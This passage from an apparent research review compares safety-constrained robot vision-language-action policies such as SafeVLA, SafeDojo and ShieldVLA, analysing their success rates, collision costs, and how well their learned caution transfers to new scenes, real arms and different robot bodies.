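| PPO on the task reward | 54.1% | 39.9% | 14.3% | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| SafeVLA, re-run | 54.3% | 45.0% | 9.3% | 26.3% | 19.5% |
| WMPO (reward only, learned simulator) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 15.8% | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| WoVR (reward only, learned simulator) | 50.6% | 37.6% | 13.0% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 11.3% | 19.5% | 16.0% |

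On average, neither constrained method lost task success in this comparison. SafeVLA raised success slightly and reduced the share of rollouts with a collision from 36 to 29 per cent. SafeDojo raised success by 12 points and had collisions in 27 per cent of rollouts.

SafeDojo beats SafeVLA by 8.25 points in safe success, a gap too large to be noise from 800 test rollouts. It leads because it finishes more tasks. The two policies collided about equally often, and about 83 per cent of each one's successes were safe. This fits the earlier suggestion that SafeDojo's imagined rollouts and progress signal matter more than its constraint.

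Safe success is stricter than plain success, but it does not measure harm, because it counts a harmless failure the same as one that smashes a glass. SafeVLA and WMPO have almost the same safe success rate, at 45.0 and 44.9 per cent, although WMPO collided in 36 per cent of its rollouts and SafeVLA in 29 per cent.

The set-up also favours some methods. SafeDojo and WMPO trained a separate policy for each task, while WoVR, and apparently SafeVLA, trained one for each suite. All the trained methods had the same number of policy updates, which for SafeDojo was between 20 and 100. SafeVLA's own experiments ran for several thousand updates, so the re-run may understate what SafeVLA can do with its usual training.

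### What an action filter gives up

Unlike the other methods, AEGIS leaves the policy unchanged and alters risky actions at run time. For each action, it solves a small optimisation problem to find a nearby action that keeps the arm outside a safety boundary around the obstacle. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced AEGIS, argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour still depends on a network's probabilistic output.

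In SafeDojo's tests, AEGIS collided least often, in 18.5 per cent of rollouts, but its success rate fell by 20 percentage points. When the task was to place a mug on a plate and a pudding box beside it, AEGIS never touched the obstacle but failed to finish in every rollout. *VLSA*, by contrast, reports a 17.25 per cent increase in success and a 59.16 per cent improvement in obstacle avoidance.

Several differences could explain the conflict. The filter depends on an accurate estimate of the obstacle's position, and the base policy may matter too. In SafeDojo's re-run, AEGIS also seems to have had less time on the long tasks. Its failed rollouts on two of them all ended at 500 steps, while every other method averaged more than 500 steps on at least one of those tasks. So neither paper alone is enough to determine how much filtering reduces task success.

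Part of the loss may come from a mismatch between training and use. A policy that never met the filter in training can find itself in unfamiliar positions after each correction. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, tested this by applying a limit during training as well. Their method works inside policies such as π0.5, which build an action chunk in several small steps from random noise. If $x$ is the current, still noisy chunk and $u$ the next step, they shorten the step so that it stops at the nearest limit:

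$$x \leftarrow x + \min(1, \alpha)\,u, \qquad \alpha = \min_{i:\, a_i^\top u > 0} \frac{b_i - a_i^\top x}{a_i^\top u}$$

Each limit $i$ has the form $a_i^\top x \le b_i$, such as a maximum reach of 40 centimetres. If the chunk currently puts the gripper at 36 centimetres and the next step would add 8, $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the step, and the gripper stops at 40. Because this shortening is part of the calculation during training, the network learns to change direction near a limit instead of pushing against it.

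A hard constraint need not reduce task success much. Ma and colleagues' method kept every step within position limits, and success averaged over four tasks rose from 75.25 to 80.25 per cent with π0.5 and fell from 83.25 to 82.00 per cent with a second policy, Fast-WAM. Correcting Fast-WAM's actions only at run time, by moving each one to the nearest permitted point, lowered success to 76.25 per cent.

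However, their limits apply to the robot's own position and speed, and most demonstrated movements probably respect them already. Avoiding a wine glass is harder to express as limits of this kind. The space around the glass is not a single convex region, so the limits would have to change as the arm moved past it.

### When a collision also spoils the task

SafeDojo argues that safe policies succeed more often because collisions block the arm, loosen its grip or move the target. The per-task results can be used to check how often this happens. The rates below are for the supervised starting policy, before any reinforcement learning.

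| Task | Rollouts with a collision | Success without a collision | Success with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 36% | 97% | 56% |
| Put the chocolate pudding in the basket | 72% | 71% | 28% |
| Put the barbecue sauce in the basket | 66% | 65% | 64% |
| Put the soup and the cream cheese in the basket | 62% | 63% | 58% |

On the first two tasks, rollouts with a collision succeeded much less often than those without, as SafeDojo's explanation predicts. On the last two, the success rates were almost the same. Each rate comes from 14 to 36 rollouts, so the figures are rough. The collisions also may not have caused the failures, since a badly aimed reach could cause both.

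In the soup and cream cheese task, the policy can hit the obstacle and still succeed. PPO on the task reward raised success from 60 to 72 per cent, but safe success fell from 24 to 14 per cent. The policy finished more often but was also more likely to hit the obstacle on the way. The re-run SafeVLA reached 56 per cent success and 32 per cent safe success, which is 16 points lower than PPO on success and 18 points higher on safe success. This is the clearest sign of a trade-off in the comparison, although with 50 rollouts for each method, the difference in success could be chance.

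Across the four long tasks, which each require two placements in a row, the re-run SafeVLA lowered success from 45 to 38 per cent and safe success from 34 to 31 per cent. The average rollout lengthened from 465 to 525 steps. Almost all of the fall in success came from one task, in which the arm places two mugs on two plates. Success there dropped from 62 to 36 per cent, while on the other three tasks it changed by four points or less, so the overall fall may not reflect a general effect of caution on long tasks.

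On the mug task, the starting policy already avoided the obstacle in 90 per cent of rollouts, so a safety constraint had little to improve. The reward-only methods also lost success there: PPO fell to 54 per cent, WMPO to 50 and WoVR to 46. Further training of any kind seems to have weakened a skill the starting policy already had. The safety constraint may have added to the damage, since SafeVLA scored lowest of the trained methods, but it can't be the only cause. SafeDojo, which is also constrained, reached 64 per cent, higher than all three reward-only methods.

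### How much depends on one starting weight

SafeDojo's ablations use a single task, moving a bowl from beside a small dish to a plate. The starting policy succeeded in only 20 per cent of rollouts on it. The effect of the multiplier's starting value was large:

| Starting weight | Success | Safe success | Share of successes that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% | 78% |
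| 0.3 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% | 72% |

Success and safe success rise and fall together across these policies, and the share of successes that were safe was lowest at the heaviest cost weight. If the policies lay along a trade-off curve, a heavier weight would lower success but make a larger share of the successes safe. The weight mostly changed how well training went. A team that tried only weights of 0.2 and 0.6 could report that stronger safety pressure lowered success by 38 points, but the policy trained at 0.6 was also less safe by SafeDojo's own measure.

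The main results use a weight of 0.2 and report the same rates on this task as the weight comparison, so the team chose the weight using a task that counts towards the benchmark score. One task in 16 can't explain the whole lead over SafeVLA. On this task, however, the re-run SafeVLA had 38 per cent safe success, and SafeDojo would have only tied with it at a weight of 0.1 and fallen below it at 0.6. A fair comparison needs the same search for every baseline, on tasks that don't count towards the final score.

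The other ablations start from a weight of 0.3, which gave 60 per cent success and 48 per cent safe success. Removing the contact predictor lowered safe success to 38 per cent. Replacing the constrained update with an unconstrained one lowered success to 40 per cent and safe success to 34 per cent. SafeDojo treats this as evidence that collisions hinder the task. But WMPO, which also has no safety cost, reached 56 per cent success on the same task, so the absence of a constraint does not by itself limit a policy to 40 per cent.

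Freezing the multiplier raised success by 8 percentage points and lowered safe success by 2, which SafeDojo describes as a trade-off. If these tests also had 50 rollouts, that is four more successes and one fewer safe success, and these differences are too small to show whether there was a trade-off.

### Telling a real trade-off from poor tuning

One policy dominates another if it has both higher success and lower cost. The dominated policy's lower success can't be a necessary trade-off for safety, because a better setting would have improved both. SafeVLA dominates the fixed penalty of 1 on all three tasks, and SafeDojo's starting weight of 0.2 dominates 0.6 if safety is judged by the share of successes that were safe. ShieldVLA has higher success and lower cost than SafeVLA on five benchmarks, which suggests that SafeVLA's results can also be improved on both measures.

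A trade-off is real when neither policy is better on both safety and task success, and further tuning of both does not remove the difference. This is most likely when the quick route touches something that does not matter to the task, such as a glass the arm can knock over and still deliver a mug. It is also likely when the safe route takes longer than the time limit allows, or when the only way to reach an object is past a fragile one. Where collisions push the target away, a drop in success after safety training is more likely to come from a badly chosen weight, too few updates or a poor cost signal.

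To tell the two apart, researchers could train each method at several budgets, including some close to zero, and plot success against the share of rollouts with a violation. Every method would need a similar number of tuning runs and the same time limit, and repeating the training at each budget would show how much of a difference is due to chance. Reporting the four outcomes in the SafeLIBERO table would show whether a policy became safer by doing the task carefully or by not doing it. Researchers should report severity separately, since none of these rates distinguishes light contact from a hard collision.

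Tests also need enough rollouts to detect the smallest loss of success that matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in success from 85 to 80 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a team needs about 900 rollouts per policy. With 200 rollouts, the size of SafeVLA's largest test set, the success rate would have to fall by about 11 points for the team to have the same chance of detecting it.

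## Does learned safety carry over to new scenes, hazards and robot bodies?

Almost all the success rates and costs compared so far come from test scenes much like the training scenes. SafeVLA's test houses are new to the robot, but the same program generated them and the training houses. A robot in someone's home will work in a kitchen that no such program produced. Five kinds of change could separate that kitchen from the training scenes:

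| Change | In the mug example | Tests of constrained VLAs |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The wine glass is tinted blue, or the light is dim | SafeVLA and ShieldVLA, in simulation |
| Layout | The glass stands behind the mug, or the room has another shape | SafeVLA and SafeDojo, in simulation |
| Type of hazard | A lit candle stands where the glass was | None with a hazard clearly absent from training |
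| Simulation to reality | A real arm reaches past a real glass | SafeDojo, with 50 trials per method; SafeVLA, with videos only |
| Robot body | The arm has a wider gripper | None without retraining |

### What a budget says about a new scene

A cost budget limits an average over rollouts, and those rollouts start from scenes drawn from some distribution $P$. Suppose that a share $\epsilon$ of the situations in a new home are unlike anything in $P$, and the rest could have come from $P$. If one rollout can cost at most $C_{\max}$, then, ignoring discounting, a policy that met its budget $d$ in training satisfies only

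$$J_C^{\text{new}}(\pi) \;\le\; (1-\epsilon)\,d + \epsilon\, C_{\max}$$

On SafeVLA's object-finding task, $d$ is about 2.3 and a rollout lasts up to 600 steps, so $C_{\max}$ is 600 at one violation per step. The limit is 8.3 if 1 per cent of situations are unfamiliar and 62 if 10 per cent are.

The robot would reach these limits only if it collided at every step in every unfamiliar situation. This is unlikely, but the training objective does not rule it out. The multiplier exists only during training, so a robot that starts hitting chairs in a new house does not become more cautious.

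### New colours and lighting

Zhang and colleagues changed how SafeVLA's simulated houses looked without moving anything. In the colour test, they recoloured floors, walls, doors, windows and ceilings. In the lighting test, they varied the tint of the lights and made them up to 50 per cent dimmer or brighter. In the material test, they gave furniture, target objects and other items new surfaces. The table shows success rate and average cumulative cost.

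| Change | Finding | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% / 1.85 | 92.8% / 0.37 | 63.7% / 8.98 |
| Colour | 80.4% / 3.10 | 90.2% / 1.82 | 60.2% / 15.34 |
| Lighting | 83.3% / 2.49 | 92.8% / 0.69 | 60.5% / 8.52 |
| Material | 83.9% / 2.98 | 91.6% / 0.64 | 65.3% / 8.24 |
| All three | 81.7% / 3.21 | 90.3% / 0.41 | 58.9% / 12.50 |

On the finding task, SafeVLA's average cost over the four altered conditions was about 2.95, or 59 per cent higher than in ordinary houses, while success fell by only four points. Cost exceeded the training budget of about 2.3 in all four conditions, even when only the paint or lighting changed. These costs are still far below the task-only policy's 12.4 in ordinary houses, but Zhang and colleagues did not run that policy in the altered houses, so the size of SafeVLA's advantage there is unknown.

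Recolouring alone raised the safety cost of picking up objects from 0.372 to 1.82, but combining it with the other two changes raised the cost only to 0.406. If colour itself were the problem, the combined condition should have been at least as bad. Over 171 test rollouts, the increase from recolouring alone amounts to about 247 extra violations, which one robot stuck against a shelf for half its time limit could produce. A few bad rollouts may therefore explain the increase. Zhang and colleagues cite the combined condition as a case where cost fell, but their figures show that it rose slightly.

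The increases in the fetching column depend on which baseline is right. The paper gives SafeVLA's cost in ordinary houses as 8.08 in its main comparison and 8.98 in the perturbation test, with the same success rate in both. Measured from 8.98, cost rises by 24 per cent on average, and new lighting and materials appear to make the robot slightly safer. Measured from 8.08, cost rises by 38 per cent on average, and every change makes the robot less safe. If the fetching budget is 20 per cent of the task-only policy's cost, it is about 8.7, so SafeVLA meets it at 8.08 but exceeds it at 8.98.

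### New wording and damaged images

Zhang and colleagues also altered the instruction and the camera images on the finding task. Replacing words with synonyms is the only one of these changes that they also tried on the task-only policy:

| Policy | Ordinary instruction | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2% / 12.4 | 57.0% / 41.5 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% / 1.9 | 74.9% / 2.5 |

The task-only policy's safety cost more than tripled, while SafeVLA's rose by about a third. This is good evidence that the constraint makes a policy less dangerous when it misunderstands a request. The likely reason is that the robot keeps moving after a misunderstanding, and training only on the task doesn't teach it to move safely.

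When the sentence structure changed, SafeVLA's success barely moved, at 82.9 per cent, but its cost rose to 3.96. Garbled text lowered success to 29.6 per cent and gave a cost of 2.55. The cost was 3.54 with flipped images and 2.64 with added noise. Only a change of order brought the cost below its usual level, to 1.29, but success fell to 19.5 per cent. SafeVLA exceeded its budget in five of the six tests.

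### ShieldVLA's advantage under the same kind of change

Tayal and Nambi ran similar tests on ShieldVLA, which trains on the task reward only in states that a safety critic rates as safe. They gave obstacles or scenes colours not used in training, such as purple and teal, and made the lighting dimmer or warmer. Each cell shows the rate of success without a violation, followed by the average cost.

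| Task and method | Ordinary | Colour | Lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, SafeVLA | 34% / 14.6 | 29% / 22.6 | 30% / 22.7 | 30% / 22.7 |
| Wheeled robot, ShieldVLA | 54% / 6.9 | 51% / 7.8 | 59% / 5.7 | 51% / 10.7 |
| Finding, SafeVLA | 59% / 1.82 | 54% / 3.42 | 59% / 2.33 | 56% / 3.27 |
| Finding, ShieldVLA | 68% / 1.44 | 70% / 1.17 | 64% / 0.91 | 70% / 0.77 |
| Fetching, SafeVLA | 34% / 8.98 | 31% / 15.1 | 32% / 8.33 | 30% / 12.7 |
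| Fetching, ShieldVLA | 49% / 5.50 | 45% / 6.20 | 45% / 6.33 | 45% / 7.18 |

Tayal and Nambi's costs for SafeVLA on finding and fetching closely match those of Zhang and colleagues. Their success rates are lower because they count only successes without a violation. Both teams found that new colours were particularly harmful on the fetching task, with costs of 15.1 and 15.3.

SafeVLA did worst on the wheeled robot. Any change of colour or lighting raised its cost to about 22.7, slightly above the task-only policy's 22.2 on the same robot in ordinary conditions. The constraint therefore no longer helped, unless the same changes would also have made the task-only policy much worse.

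ShieldVLA had a lower safety cost than SafeVLA in every comparison. But with both changes at once, its cost on the wheeled robot rose by 55 per cent, the same proportion as SafeVLA's. (*ShieldVLA* defines this condition both as the two changes together and as an average over the separate variants. The first definition fits better, because a cost of 10.7 can't be the average of 7.8 and 5.7.) On the finding task, ShieldVLA's cost fell under every change.

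Tayal and Nambi attribute this robustness to the critic, whose values they say become more conservative when a scene looks unfamiliar, so the gate fires earlier and steers the policy into recovery. But the gate is used only during training, and the policy runs without it at test time, so this can't account for the results. The robustness may instead come from ShieldVLA's policy passing obstacles at a greater distance, which leaves room for error when an obstacle looks different. Measuring the policy's clearances in ordinary and altered scenes would test this.

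### Obstacles in new places

A policy can ignore new colours, but it must move differently when an obstacle is in a new place. The SafeLIBERO results in the previous section came from Level I, where the obstacle stands near the object that the arm must move. In Level II, the obstacle is further away but in the arm's path. Every method was trained only on Level I, and *SafeDojo* tested them all on both levels, running 800 rollouts per method on each.

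| Method | Safe success, Level I | Safe success, Level II | Collisions, Level I | Collisions, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting policy | 39.0% | 43.4% | 36.1% | 29.4% |
| AEGIS (action filter) | 28.5% | 30.5% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
| PPO on the task reward | 39.9% | 43.3% | 38.6% | 29.6% |
| SafeVLA, re-run | 45.0% | 49.5% | 28.8% | 24.1% |
| WMPO (reward only) | 44.9% | 46.1% | 35.6% | 31.8% |
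| WoVR (reward only) | 37.6% | 44.0% | 40.5% | 25.8% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 49.6% | 27.3% | 26.3% |

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA in safe success shrank from 8.25 percentage points to 0.12 (49.62 against 49.50 per cent), a difference of one rollout in 800.

Level II is easier for the starting policy, so a method can score higher there even if none of its learned safety transferred. Comparing each method with the starting policy on the same level is more informative. SafeVLA gained 6.0 points on Level I and 6.1 on Level II, so its improvement carried over in full. SafeDojo's gain fell from 14.3 points on Level I to 6.3 on Level II, less than half. SafeDojo also collided slightly more often on Level II than WoVR, which has no safety cost, although the gap is small enough to be chance.

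The difference may come from how many layouts each policy was trained on. Each SafeDojo policy was trained on a single task, while each re-run SafeVLA policy was apparently trained on four. A policy trained on only one task, with the obstacle near the target, can learn a fixed detour around that spot, but a fixed detour is less useful across four tasks.

*SafeDojo* concludes that the learned safety signals transfer to unseen obstacle positions. But the contact predictor that produces those signals is used only during training, so the test measures only the policy's movements. The result would be the same whether or not the predictor was accurate on Level II.

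Results on a single task can also be much worse than the average. When the arm had to place two mugs on two plates, the starting policy collided in 10 per cent of rollouts on Level I and 58 per cent on Level II. Between the same levels, SafeDojo's collision rate rose from 10 to 68 per cent and its safe success rate fell from 62 to 6 per cent, while SafeVLA's collision rate rose from 6 to 64 per cent. On Level II, where the obstacle had moved, neither constrained policy was safer than the starting policy.

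In one of the 16 tasks, the job changes as well as the layout, so the task doesn't test layout alone. On Level I the arm opens a drawer and puts a bowl inside, and on Level II it puts cream cheese in the bowl.

AEGIS had the fewest collisions on both levels, which supports *VLSA*'s argument for enforcing a boundary at run time. The filter locates the obstacle in each scene, so it doesn't depend on where obstacles were in training. But AEGIS also had a low success rate on both levels.

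### New kinds of room

Zhang and colleagues trained one version of SafeVLA in single rooms without risky arrangements. It had a cost of 5.01 and a success rate of 64.5 per cent, against 1.85 and 86.5 per cent for the full version. The policy trained in full houses with a fixed penalty also did better on both measures, with a cost of 4.76 and a success rate of 75 per cent.

On this task, then, varied training scenes mattered at least as much as the choice between an adaptive and a fixed weight. The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the robot needed more rooms or more hazards. The difference matters to a developer because more houses are easy to generate, while someone has to think of the hazardous arrangements.

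Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeVLA in DivScene, a collection of 81 scene types that includes shops, offices and hospitals. None of the policies had trained there.

| Scene group | Task reward only | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Store | 33% / 15.1 | 42% / 2.3 |
| Home | 50% / 11.0 | 51% / 0.5 |
| Leisure | 32% / 12.5 | 35% / 1.5 |
| Working | 30% / 7.8 | 30% / 0.6 |
| Public | 35% / 10.1 | 35% / 0.9 |
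| Safety critical (such as hospitals) | 32% / 3.5 | 32% / 0.4 |
| Average | 37% / 10.5 | 39% / 1.0 |

In new layouts, SafeVLA's safety cost was about 90 per cent lower than the task-only policy's, slightly better than the 85 per cent reduction on the finding task in ordinary test houses. This is the best evidence that a constrained VLA's caution can carry over, even though both policies succeeded at finding things far less often than in ordinary houses.

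Both policies had their lowest costs in the group that includes hospitals, although Zhang and colleagues call this group particularly challenging. The low costs may not mean that the policies behaved more safely there. The robot may have had fewer chances to collide, or the five kinds of violation, which the team defined with household scenes in mind, may have missed some of what can go wrong in a hospital. For example, a robot that pulled out a patient's drip would incur a cost only if the accident also matched one of the five checks.

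### Tasks that cannot be finished

Zhang and colleagues used unfamiliar goals and instructions to build another set of scenes in which every policy fails. The average cost was 71.68 for the task-only policy, 14.63 for the imitation policy that both methods started from, and 2.20 for SafeVLA. The gap between the first two suggests that reinforcement learning on the task reward makes a robot more persistent, and that persistence is dangerous when the goal cannot be achieved.

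SafeVLA's cost of 2.20 is also within its training budget for the finding task, which it exceeded in recoloured houses. The cost is low partly because SafeVLA's robot often stopped moving when it made no progress. Stopping is sensible, but a stationary robot can't hit anything, so the test provides less evidence of how well the robot avoids obstacles. Dividing the cost by the distance travelled would distinguish a robot that moves carefully from one that stops early.

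In one demonstration clip, the task-only robot gets trapped in a narrow hallway while looking for a rolling pin and keeps colliding with furniture and walls. Zhang and colleagues write that SafeVLA's robot moves more cautiously in the same scene, with fewer and gentler collisions. The clips are illustrations, though, and the measured cost doesn't include force, so no figures support the claim about gentler contact.

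### Hazards outside the list

To check that SafeVLA had learned more than its original list of five violations, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to study unsafe behaviour in recorded rollouts and propose new categories. They chose five: improper contact with electrical appliances, aimless movement such as spinning, getting stuck in doorways, making objects fall, and hitting walls. SafeVLA had never trained on these categories, and its total cost for them was 0.53 per rollout, against 9.65 for the imitation policy and 11.14 for the task-only policy. (The task-only policy's five separate costs add up to only 8.15, so one of the published figures must be wrong. SafeVLA's advantage is large either way.)

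However, the new categories mostly relabel old violations. Zhang and colleagues found that the original five checks had already caught between 95 and 100 per cent of the events in each new category. For example, a robot that hits a wall in a tight corner violates both the old corner rule and the new wall rule, so training that reduces corner violations must also reduce wall violations. The team reasonably presents the overlap as evidence that the original list was representative, but it also means the test can't show that learned safety transfers to a new type of hazard.

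The categories are also limited to hazards that GPT-4 could find in the recorded rollouts, which came from the same kind of simulated house. They therefore leave out hazards such as a lit candle or a child's hand.

Learned safety should carry over to some new hazards more easily than others. SafeVLA mostly learned to avoid touching anything but its target, which would protect a candle as well as a chair. That habit wouldn't help with a hazard that involves no contact, such as carrying coffee over an open laptop, or when the danger depends on what the object is. Among the training hazards, dangerous equipment depends most on telling harmful objects from harmless ones. SafeVLA touched such equipment less often than the imitation policy it started from. But this was the only category in which SafeVLA did worse than the task-only policy, although both rarely touched the equipment.

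The fairest test would leave one category out of training and then measure safety on it, but nobody appears to have done this for a constrained VLA. Run-time overrides also have trouble with unfamiliar conditions. SEVI's critic missed 43 per cent of unsafe attempts when the objects and cables in its USB task were unfamiliar. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that learned safety mechanisms may fail unexpectedly in situations that differ substantially from training, and recommends run-time monitoring and human oversight.

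### From simulation to a real arm

SafeDojo reports the only real-robot success rates published for the constrained VLAs discussed here. It tested seven methods on Franka Panda arms with a box-shaped obstacle in the robot's usual path. The five tasks were moving a bowl to a plate, choosing an apple from several objects, putting bread in a toaster, stacking blocks, and stacking blocks with two arms. Each method had 10 trials per task, or 50 in total. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

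| Method | Successes out of 50 | Safe successes out of 50 | Share of successes that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting policy | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| AEGIS (action filter) | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| PPO on the task reward | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| SafeVLA, re-run | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| WMPO (reward only) | 26 | 9 | 35% |
| WoVR (reward only) | 33 | 11 | 33% |
| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 | 92% |

SafeDojo's safe success rate was 70 per cent (95 per cent interval roughly 56 to 81), and SafeVLA's was 36 per cent (about 24 to 50). The intervals don't overlap, so SafeDojo's overall lead in these trials is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the intervals are valid only if the 50 trials were independent, and they don't include variation between training runs. The evidence for single tasks is much weaker. SafeDojo moved the bowl safely in 9 of 10 trials and SafeVLA in 5 of 10, a gap that could easily arise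 by chance.

The last column gives the share of successes that were safe, which was about nine in ten for both constrained methods and about a third for the two reward-only methods that trained in a learned simulator. WoVR, for example, finished the task in 33 trials but touched the box in 22 of them. The safety cost therefore seems to have made a clear difference on a real arm, much larger than in simulation. This may be because the most direct route led into the box.

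These rates don't show how often the robots hit the box in failed trials. SafeVLA failed 30 times, and anywhere from none to all of those failures could have involved collisions.

For each task, the team adapted the system with 50 collision-free demonstrations on the real robot, so the trials also don't test direct transfer from simulation to reality. All the data on collisions came from simulation, which is useful to developers because they don't have to crash a robot to collect it. But demonstrations of people avoiding obstacles also teach avoidance, and the starting policy's poor results show only that such demonstrations were not enough on their own.

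Zhang and colleagues also ran SafeVLA on a physical robot for the picking-up task and report obstacle avoidance consistent with the simulation. They published videos but no number of trials, success rate or collision rate. The set-up also removed much of what makes transfer difficult. Pretrained vision software converted camera images into object positions and orientations, so the policy did not have to process raw images of a real room. A separate controller handled the motors, and the team tuned the simulator's physics to match the real robot's movements.

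These engineering choices are sensible, but they mean the videos give little evidence of whether a VLA that learned caution from simulated images would stay cautious when it saw real ones. SPOC, the imitation policy behind SafeVLA, had earlier succeeded in 56 per cent of real-world attempts, so its task skills carry over to some extent. Zhang and colleagues list extensive tests on physical robots as a necessary next step. ShieldVLA has no results on a physical robot, and Tayal and Nambi expect that using it on one would require recalibrating the hazard scorer and setting a new threshold for the gate.

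### A different robot body

A robot's shape determines which movements are safe. Suppose a policy learned to pass a wine glass with the centre of its gripper seven centimetres away. A gripper that extends four centimetres from its centre clears the glass by three, but one that extends eight centimetres hits it with the same movement. A longer forearm causes a similar problem further back, out of the wrist camera's view.

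ShieldVLA's five benchmarks cover a simulated car, a wheeled robot, a mobile robot with an arm, and a fixed arm. Tayal and Nambi trained a separate policy and critic for each environment, and wrote different hazard questions for the household and tabletop robots. The results show that the training method works on several kinds of robot, but they don't show whether safe behaviour learned on one robot carries over to another. SafeVLA's tests on other base models have the same limitation, because they repeated the safety training for each model.

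SafeVLA's physical robot had a different body from the simulated one, with two Realman arms and robotic hands instead of a single arm on a mobile base. But the paper reports no success or collision rates for the physical robot, and the simulator was adjusted to match it, so this is hard to count as a test of transfer between bodies.

SafeDojo's two-armed stacking task comes closest to measuring whether learned safety carries over to a new robot body. All its collision data came from a simulated robot with one arm, and SafeDojo completed 5 of 10 attempts with two real arms without touching the box. WoVR, trained only for task success, completed 4 and touched the box every time. But the adaptation included 50 demonstrations with both arms, and the arms worked one after the other, so the job was much like a single-arm task for each. With only 10 trials, SafeDojo's true rate could plausibly be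 anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent. The trials also counted only contact with the box as unsafe, so a collision between the two arms, the one hazard that a second arm adds, would not have counted.
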